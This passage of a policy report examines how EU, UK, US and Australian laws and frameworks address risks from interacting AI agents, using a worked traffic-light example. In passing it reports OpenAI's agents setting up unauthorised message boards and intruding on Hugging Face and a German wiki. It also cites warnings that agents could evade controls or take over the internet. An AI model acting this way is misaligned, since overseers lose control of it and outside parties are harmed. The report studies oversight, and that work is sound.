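That is a high figure for something that could kill a million people, but it doesn't measure how likely machines are to take over an economy, since a stock market crash caused by trading agents could pass the $100 billion threshold and be over within a week. The five-year limit also suits sudden disasters better than a slow loss of influence, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may picture security-related harms more easily than gradual social change. They also warn that specialists often give higher probabilities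 to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. On the other hand, the experts answered months before OpenAI's agents set up their message boards, so they couldn't take that into account.

Two of the other risks are more relevant to the dispute between Critch, Kulveit and their critics. The experts gave the concentration of power an 18 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe without new measures and an 11 per cent chance with them. For competition between AI developers or states, the chance fell from about 17 per cent to 7 per cent. The panel apparently thought it would be easier to restrain this competition than to stop a few people or companies from gaining too much power, although the ranges of uncertainty were wide.

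The experts disagreed about whether the companies that supply computing power and data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues think more evidence would not settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how much a company is to blame for harm it makes possible but does not directly cause.

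## Laws and proposals for keeping humans in control

Most AI rules place duties on the company that makes a system or the organisation that uses it. They work better when a single system causes the harm than when the harm comes from an exchange between systems with different owners. The EU has the most detailed rules, but it has postponed the part that matters most for infrastructure until December 2027. The US Congress is still considering several bills.

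### Infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, allows AI to run infrastructure but requires safeguards for uses it classes as "high-risk". These include AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in aircraft and trains may come under separate product laws.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this entry narrowly. The AI must directly protect people or property from physical harm, and the operator must be one that its government has formally identified as critical. The guidelines aren't binding, but their examples show where the Commission would draw the line:

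| What the AI system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| Detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges | Yes |
| Translates between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing anything itself | No |
| Forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid | No |

In the last example, the European Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead the grid's staff and electricity traders and so affect the stability of the supply. It still leaves the system out of the high-risk category because the link between the forecast and the harm is indirect. The Act's coverage is therefore weaker for AI whose advice people routinely follow than for AI that controls infrastructure. But a supplier can't escape the high-risk category just by adding a human approval step, because the classification depends on the system's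 purpose.

The Act covers less of the economy. Its high-risk list includes decisions about public benefits, people's credit scores, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It doesn't include share trading, shop prices or the award of public contracts. The Act's definition of AI would also exclude some harmful programs, because it requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. Australia's Robodebt program applied a fixed rule, so it probably wouldn't have counted as AI.

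### Article 14 and the postponement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. They should also know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must appoint overseers with the necessary training and authority and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

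The Act sets no response time or minimum number of staff. It requires only that oversight match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A city with one trained overseer for 400 junctions might technically comply even if that person could not handle problems at many junctions at once.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Older systems are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but the European Commission notes that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

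The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as optimising performance, making a service more efficient or automating a task. A supplier might therefore try to sell a traffic-light controller as a tool for reducing congestion, but this might not work because the amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still includes components whose failure endangers people. The Commission published its draft guidelines two months before the amendment, so the examples in them could change in the final version.

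### A traffic-light controller and a delivery fleet

An invented example shows how the Act would apply to two AI systems that negotiate. A European city uses an AI controller for its traffic lights, and a delivery company uses an agent to plan its vans' routes. The agent offers to keep the vans out of the centre at rush hour if the controller gives them longer green lights on a ring road. The controller accepts because the deal reduces congestion in the centre.

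At one junction on the ring road, the lights repeat every 90 seconds. The deal cuts a side street's green light from 30 seconds to 20. At one car every two seconds, that lets 10 cars through per cycle instead of 15. If 12 cars arrive each cycle, the queue grows by two each time and reaches 80 cars after an hour. An ambulance that needs the side street then has to get past them.

The controller would probably be high-risk, provided the government has identified the city's road authority as critical. Its supplier would have to make oversight possible, and the city would need a trained person who could cancel the deal and return the lights to fixed timings. The delivery agent probably wouldn't be high-risk under the road traffic entry, because a delivery company is neither a road authority nor an operator of traffic systems. It might be high-risk for another reason, if it assigned work to drivers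 based on their individual behaviour. But the company would then oversee how the agent treated its drivers, and would have no reason to look at the queue.

Neither operator has a clear duty to examine what the two systems do together. The city's overseer can see that the lights have changed and perhaps read the messages, but can't see why the company's agent made the deal or stop it from making similar ones with neighbouring towns. The company's staff see only that deliveries are faster.

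The European Commission partly addresses this problem. It would treat several AI systems as one system if they work together for an intended high-risk purpose, and this specifically includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. This would help if one supplier sold the controller and the agent as a pair, or if the city had arranged the link. The city might also take on a supplier's duties if it had substantially modified the controller. But the Act starts from the purpose that a supplier intended, and no supplier would have intended the combination if the two systems had connected through an ordinary booking service and negotiated the deal on their own.

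Reed and colleagues describe a similar gap within a single supply chain. The developer of a model knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the customers may never hear about those weaknesses. Some risks appear only when components from different suppliers interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but also give suppliers duties based on what each knows and can prevent. In the traffic example, that might require the delivery company to warn the city that its agent bargains for road space.

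### Shared suppliers in finance

Financial regulators have instead focused on firms' dependence on the same suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to record their technology suppliers and to have an exit plan for any service that supports a critical function. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical if many important firms rely on it and would find it hard to replace. They can then inspect the supplier, demand information and recommend changes. If the supplier doesn't cooperate, they can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover each day, for up to six months.

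The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models along with computing power. It did not name any company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Britain's regime for "critical third parties" also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the supplier must then test its resilience and report serious incidents. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee criticised the delay and urged the Treasury to designate the most important AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

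Both regimes address hidden dependence on a shared supplier, a danger that the AI Act largely misses. Suppose a bank buys its main trading agent from one company and a backup from another, and both companies rent the same underlying model. The bank appears to have two suppliers, but a fault in the model could disable both agents. DORA requires firms to record important subcontractors, which should reveal the overlap. DORA would do less about a fall in prices caused by agents from unrelated suppliers reacting to one another, as trading programs did in 2010, because every supplier could be working normally.

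### A framework for agents that cross organisations

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) for the Australian government. The framework deals directly with agents from different organisations. It has three tiers, defined by how much common governance any two interacting agents can rely on.

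In the first tier, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations agree on shared rules, but each controls only its own agents. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no authority over them all, so each should distrust the others until it can verify who they are and what they are allowed to do. The city and the delivery company would be in the second tier if the city set conditions that every agent had to meet before negotiating with its lights, and in the third if it did not.

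Reid and colleagues also sort controls by purpose. The city could use all four types:

| Type of control | Purpose | Example for the traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Supports the other controls | Registered owners for all agents, and a shared log of messages |
| Prevention | Makes failure less likely | No deal may take more than 5 seconds of green from any street |
| Recovery | Limits the damage | Fixed timings return when a queue reaches 20 cars |
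| Assurance | Checks that the controls work | Staff test the return to fixed timings every month |

The 5-second limit would have prevented the queue in the example, because the side street would have kept 25 seconds of green, enough for 12 cars per cycle. But the city could not impose the limit on a neighbouring town or see deals that the agent made there. Doing either would require an agreement between the towns, and perhaps a technical standard that all suppliers of such agents followed.

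Reid and colleagues offer a voluntary framework that doesn't prescribe particular controls or recommend laws. They found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely deliberately connected agents across different parts of their business. Governments and standards bodies may therefore still have time to set rules before companies build systems that would be expensive to change.

Reid and colleagues wrongly assume that an organisation enters the second or third tier by choice. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face and the German wiki without anyone at OpenAI choosing to let them. An organisation in the first tier therefore also needs to check that its agents can't leave that tier.

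### Bills in the US Congress

The American proposals concentrate on developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
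| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards that models must meet | Government staff based inside AI companies |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It exists only as a discussion draft, whose sponsors include Don Beyer, the congressman who asked the FAA to pause SMART. Government staff would test models before companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of its agents' message boards. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. According to *Jacobs, Maloy,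 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also require companies to report incidents and would let states adopt stronger protections. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost immediately.

Neither the sponsors nor Hashim and colleagues mention a specific rule on communication between agents. A regulator could partly fill this gap by testing groups of agents as well as individual models, if the final law gave it enough discretion.

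The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could give Hugging Face or the operator of the German wiki a way to recover their costs. The liability rule would be harder to apply if two companies' agents together caused damage that neither would have caused alone. The bills would also do little about the traffic-light delay, because a city's controller need not use a frontier model and the delay comes from a deal between two working systems.

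A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down their largest commercial systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, but it probably wouldn't have covered that incident, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems offered to outside customers and to incidents outside structured testing.

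Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump can veto its bills and has opposed measures that might slow the AI industry. In September, he and the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

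### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants an international agreement first, and on 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

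Communication between agents isn't one of those four subjects, though negotiators could include it under oversight or disclosure. For example, countries could agree to tell one another when agents set up an unauthorised channel, which would help if the channel ran through a website in another country. The compact is not currently binding, and a general promise of human control would leave each government to decide how much control is enough.

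### Time, legible information and manual control

Whatever the law requires, an overseer can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm occurs

Suppose the queue in the side street starts to block another junction after an hour. If the overseers notice it after 15 minutes, take 10 minutes to find the cause and 5 to cancel the deal, they have half an hour to spare. There was no such margin in the Flash Crash, which is why circuit breakers are automatic. A law that requires a human to approve each decision would either make a fast system too slow to be useful or turn approval into a formality.

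The amount of information can be as much of a problem as the speed. If the city has 400 junctions and the controller sets each one's timings 40 times an hour, it makes 16,000 decisions an hour. Checking each for ten seconds would take about 45 people working without a break. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that oversight should rely more on limits built into the system and on controls that can grow with the number of agents. People would then set the limits and investigate exceptions.

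Those investigations depend on records that people can understand. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits of frontier AI developers, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. The logs required by the AI Act may still be hard to understand if agents exchange numbers instead of words. For a few critical systems, regulators could require agents with different owners to communicate in plain text, although this would make them somewhat slower.

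People must also be able to run the system after they stop the AI. Three regional electricity companies in Ukraine had to run their networks by hand after a cyberattack on 23 December 2015. Attackers took over the companies' control computers and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Kim Zetter (2016) reported in *Wired* that the attackers also disabled equipment at 16 substations, so staff could no longer operate the breakers there remotely. Crews drove to substations and closed breakers by hand, and the power was back within one to six hours. More than two months later, workers still had to operate the breakers at the 16 substations manually.

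People carried out that attack, but a company shutting out a faulty AI system would also need equipment that works by hand and enough trained staff to reach it. Zetter noted that many American power companies had no manual backup. The crews in Ukraine had a fairly simple task, because closing a breaker reconnects customers to a network that still has power. Replacing the computer that balances supply and demand across a whole grid would be much harder.

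The rules do little to preserve this ability. Article 14 requires a way to stop the AI, but doesn't require the operator to practise working without it. The European Commission would take a backup system into account when deciding whether an AI system is a safety component. That is reasonable while the backup works. But if an AI system is kept out of the high-risk category partly because of its backup, and the city later lets the backup decay, the classification will rest on a safeguard that no longer works. DORA's exit plans come closer to what is needed, but they may also fail if nobody has rehearsed them.

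### The case against heavy rules

Strict rules can lead to deaths and injuries if they delay a system that makes people safer. Suppose an AI traffic controller would prevent 30 injuries a year in a city, and reviewing it for approval takes 16 months. The controller would have prevented 40 injuries in that time. If the review reduces the chance of a citywide failure that would injure 500 people from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it prevents 20 injuries on average (0.04 × 500). In this example, the review does more harm than good, but it would prevent more injuries than it caused if it took six months or if the possible failure would injure 1,500 people.

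Approval can be slow. In aviation, the corrected TCAS standard was not approved until almost six years after the Überlingen collision. The collision also showed that a law giving people the final say in every case would make some systems more dangerous.

Compliance also costs money, and the EU found its rules more burdensome than it had expected. The European Parliament and Council blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A supplier can't easily prove that it meets a requirement before anyone has defined how to measure compliance. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily than small ones, so heavy rules could leave cities and banks with fewer suppliers to choose from. More of them would then depend on the same software and fail at the same time if it failed.

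Anthropic has proposed a lighter law to members of Congress. Its draft, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, would let the government block a model only with a judge's order, and only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

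A high threshold for intervention protects useful systems from needless interference, and it might be enough against a sudden seizure of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of such a seizure in September, saying that a group of agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. But a high threshold would not cover a gradual handover, in which no single step poses an imminent risk and every system does what its owner wants.

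The burden of oversight depends partly on which systems the rules cover. A city can return its traffic lights to fixed timings in minutes, so it has little need for a long approval process as long as it sets limits and practises the change. An electricity grid or a payment system is much harder to run without its software, so regulators have a stronger case for requiring readable records and regular manual drills, even if these make the service somewhat slower or more expensive.
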